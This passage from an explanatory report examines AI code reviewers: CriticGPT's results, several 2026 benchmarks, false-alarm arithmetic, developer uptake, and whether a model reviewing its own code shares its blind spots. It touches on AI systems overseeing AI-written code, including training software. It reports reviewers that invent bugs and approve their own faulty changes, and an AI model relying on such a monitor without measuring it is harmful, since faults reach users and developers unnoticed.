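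When reviewing code, the system produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more imaginary ones.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the humans had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the humans did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know the relevant libraries. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

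CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced alone. Their edited reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a human had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison slightly favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% covers answers in general. About three quarters of the flagged answers had no large change in rating.

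An early version of the critic didn't significantly help contractors choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming contest problem. The main tests used short pieces of code from a single file, so they couldn't cover faults like the one in Claude Code, which depended on several systems.

### Newer benchmarks

AI reviewers' detection rates range from 5% to 72% across four benchmarks from 2026, largely because the benchmarks test different things. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) introduces *c-CRAB*, which measures how often an AI reviewer raises the same issues as human reviewers did. This penalises a tool for finding something the humans missed. *OpenCodeReview* likewise compares comments with a list of known issues.

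The other two start from bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes known bugs from 11 open-source Python projects and traces each back to the pull request that introduced it. CRBugBench (Yang and colleagues) has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects in five languages. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the code was merged, and in the other half people found it only afterwards.

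| Source | Known faults found | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | About 40% | None reported |
| *OpenCodeReview* | 5% to 29% | 7% to 38% of comments matched a known issue |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 72% in the top five comments | None reported |
| Pereira and colleagues | Up to about 33% | 78% of one product's comments were useful |

The gap between 33% and 72% probably reflects differences in the reviewers more than in the bugs. Pereira and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-5.2, mostly by showing them the change without letting them explore the repository. Yang and colleagues tested agents, and the best result rose from 48% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 72% with Claude Opus 5 in about five months. Both benchmarks omit the newest models, so current agents may do better.

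*OpenCodeReview* shows the trade-off most clearly. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, found 23% to 29% of the known issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. OpenAI's Codex found 5%, and 28% of its comments matched. The paper's own tool found 12% to 20%, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched, but its developers had an incentive to choose settings that favoured it. A comment that matches no known issue may still be correct, because the list may be incomplete.

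An AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. In Pereira and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini Code Assist wrote useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8% of the known bugs. A developer who judged it by its comments might overestimate how well it catches bugs. Usefulness is also partly a matter of opinion. Language models did the scoring, and when three expert developers labelled 60 comments, pairs of developers agreed on only 48% to 75% of them.

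Yang and colleagues' study comes from Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the Copilot software that ran most of the agents, so its finding that Copilot beat Claude Code as a harness calls for some caution. There is less reason to doubt the comparison between models, because the best ones came from another company. The researchers checked 40 tasks and judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have found.

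The best agent in the study found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64% of those they had missed, and a second reviewer is useful mostly for catching what the first one missed. Detection also fell by up to 25.5% on private code from two very large company repositories, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This drop matters for AI developers because their training software is also private. Bugs in training software can also be hard to see in the change itself, as with BLOOM's misplaced instruction, which looked reasonable to anyone who saw only the changed lines.

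Bugs were also harder to find in larger changes. Under the study's statistical model, an agent with a 70% chance of finding a bug in one change would have about a 58% chance in an otherwise similar change one standard deviation larger. AI authors tend to make larger changes, which makes review harder for both people and AI reviewers.

### How many alarms are right?

As with the screening of training environments, many alarms are false when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 16 faulty changes and 49 sound ones. That makes 65 alarms, of which about a quarter are right. In general, if a share p of changes is faulty, d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound changes wrongly flagged, then

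share of alarms that are right = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 1.6%. Raising d to 100% would help much less, because only 20 of 69 alarms (29%) would then be right.

For serious faults, it may still be good if a quarter of the alarms are correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, a team needs about 11 hours to check all 65, or 40 minutes for each fault it finds. Reading all 1,000 changes carefully would take weeks. But if the number of changes tripled, as it did at He and colleagues' company, the same reviewer would raise 195 alarms.

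How people respond to the AI reviewer's alarms matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a person who reads every change would catch half of all faults, which is close to the result of Braz and colleagues' experiment, where 52% of participants found the ordinary bug.

| What people do | Faults caught out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Read every change, with no AI reviewer | 10 |
| Check only the alarms | 16 |
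| Check only the alarms, and wrongly dismiss a quarter of the correct ones | 12 |
| Check the alarms and read every other change | 18 |

The last row assumes that people catch half of the four faults the AI reviewer misses. This gives the best result but is also the hardest to sustain, because only 4 of the 935 unflagged changes are faulty and a reader will nearly always find nothing. Having people read only the flagged changes is also risky when nobody has measured the AI reviewer's detection rate. If it caught only 40% of the faults in a company's own code, people reading only the flagged changes would catch 8 faults, fewer than they catch without the AI reviewer.

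AI reviewers usually find more faults when asked for more comments, but someone has to read all the extra comments. When Yang and colleagues told one OpenAI model to be more comprehensive, it wrote about 150 more comments per 100 changes and found about seven more of the known bugs. Some of the other comments may have been right about other problems. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that language models tend to fault correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

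### Do developers act on the comments?

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that the AI suggestions developers didn't adopt were wrong, since it is socially easier to ignore a program than a colleague.

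Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that both explanations are partly true. Among developers with experience of AI reviews, 35% said the comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 45% said code authors failed to engage with them that often. More than half said the comments regularly missed important issues. Even so, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse.

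The same survey found that people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume. They probably started using it because they were overloaded, but if AI review solved the problem, they should be coping better by now. In an earlier industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, which Yang and colleagues summarise, developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

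### Sharing the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer may come from the same model that wrote the code, and could then repeat that model's mistake. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested this on code that models had modernised. In 262 cases the new code behaved differently from the old, and the model that had written it approved 83 of them (32%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%. The model that made the most errors caught all of them, so a model's skill at writing code is a poor guide to how well it reviews its own work.

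Part of this bias may come from the conversation rather than the model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study in which 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when someone presented them as another author's work. Those models were of an older kind that doesn't reason before answering, so the effect may be smaller now. If it still holds for current models, starting the review in a fresh session, as Kleene's reviewers do, would remove some of the bias at no extra cost.

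A fresh session can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a 52% overlap between two reviews by the same model, measured as the findings they shared divided by all the distinct findings they made. If each review made ten findings, about seven would be the same, so the second review would add about three.

The evidence is mixed on whether a different company's model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and Codex review their own and each other's programs. Reviewing its own work helped Codex but not Claude, perhaps because Claude had already checked its draft more thoroughly. Some reviews turned a correct program into a wrong one. Yang and colleagues combined three reviews of each change. Detection rose from 57% to 61% when one model wrote all three reviews, and to 60% when three different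 models wrote them. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as a single review.

That result doesn't settle the matter, because many of the changes in CRBugBench date from before AI wrote much code, and an AI reviewer is less likely to share blind spots with a human author than with an author that is the same model. A better test would take faults that one model had introduced and compare how often that model and others found them.

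### People and AI together

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers alone catch 50% of the bugs in their benchmark, the best agent alone catches 72%, and the two together catch 82%. Nobody ran a trial of the combination. The 50% follows from how the researchers built the benchmark, with 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that they had missed. The combined figure adds the 64% of missed bugs that the agent found:

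(500 + 0.642 × 500) / 1,000 = 82.1%

This assumes that people would still catch all of their 500 bugs if they had an AI review. A controlled experiment with expert developers, which Yang and colleagues also summarise, gives a reason to doubt that. The AI reviews redirected the attention of the experts, who found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. CriticGPT's results were more encouraging, but the contractors in that study had nearly an hour for each short example, and few reviewers with a doubled workload have that much time.

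Reviewers also worry about relying too much on AI. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% said that at least half the time they feared their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. This was the only major problem with AI review for which the developers suggested no helpful remedy. Showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own might help, although this would save less time.

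The strongest argument for AI review is coverage. An AI reviewer can read every change, including the third of changes that no human reviewed at He and colleagues' company. It can also follow a value through several repositories, as Opus 4.7 did when it found the Claude Code bug. In CRBugBench, agents were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

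People can also supply rules that an AI reviewer wouldn't infer from the code. An engineer who knows that a grader should never receive the model's reasoning can write this down once, and the AI reviewer can check it in every later change to a training environment. Of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey, 55% had used or seen such team-specific instructions. Their favourite remedy overall was to require authors to review a change themselves, or with AI, before asking a colleague to read it. That would catch some errors early and leave colleagues more time to consider whether the change should be made at all.
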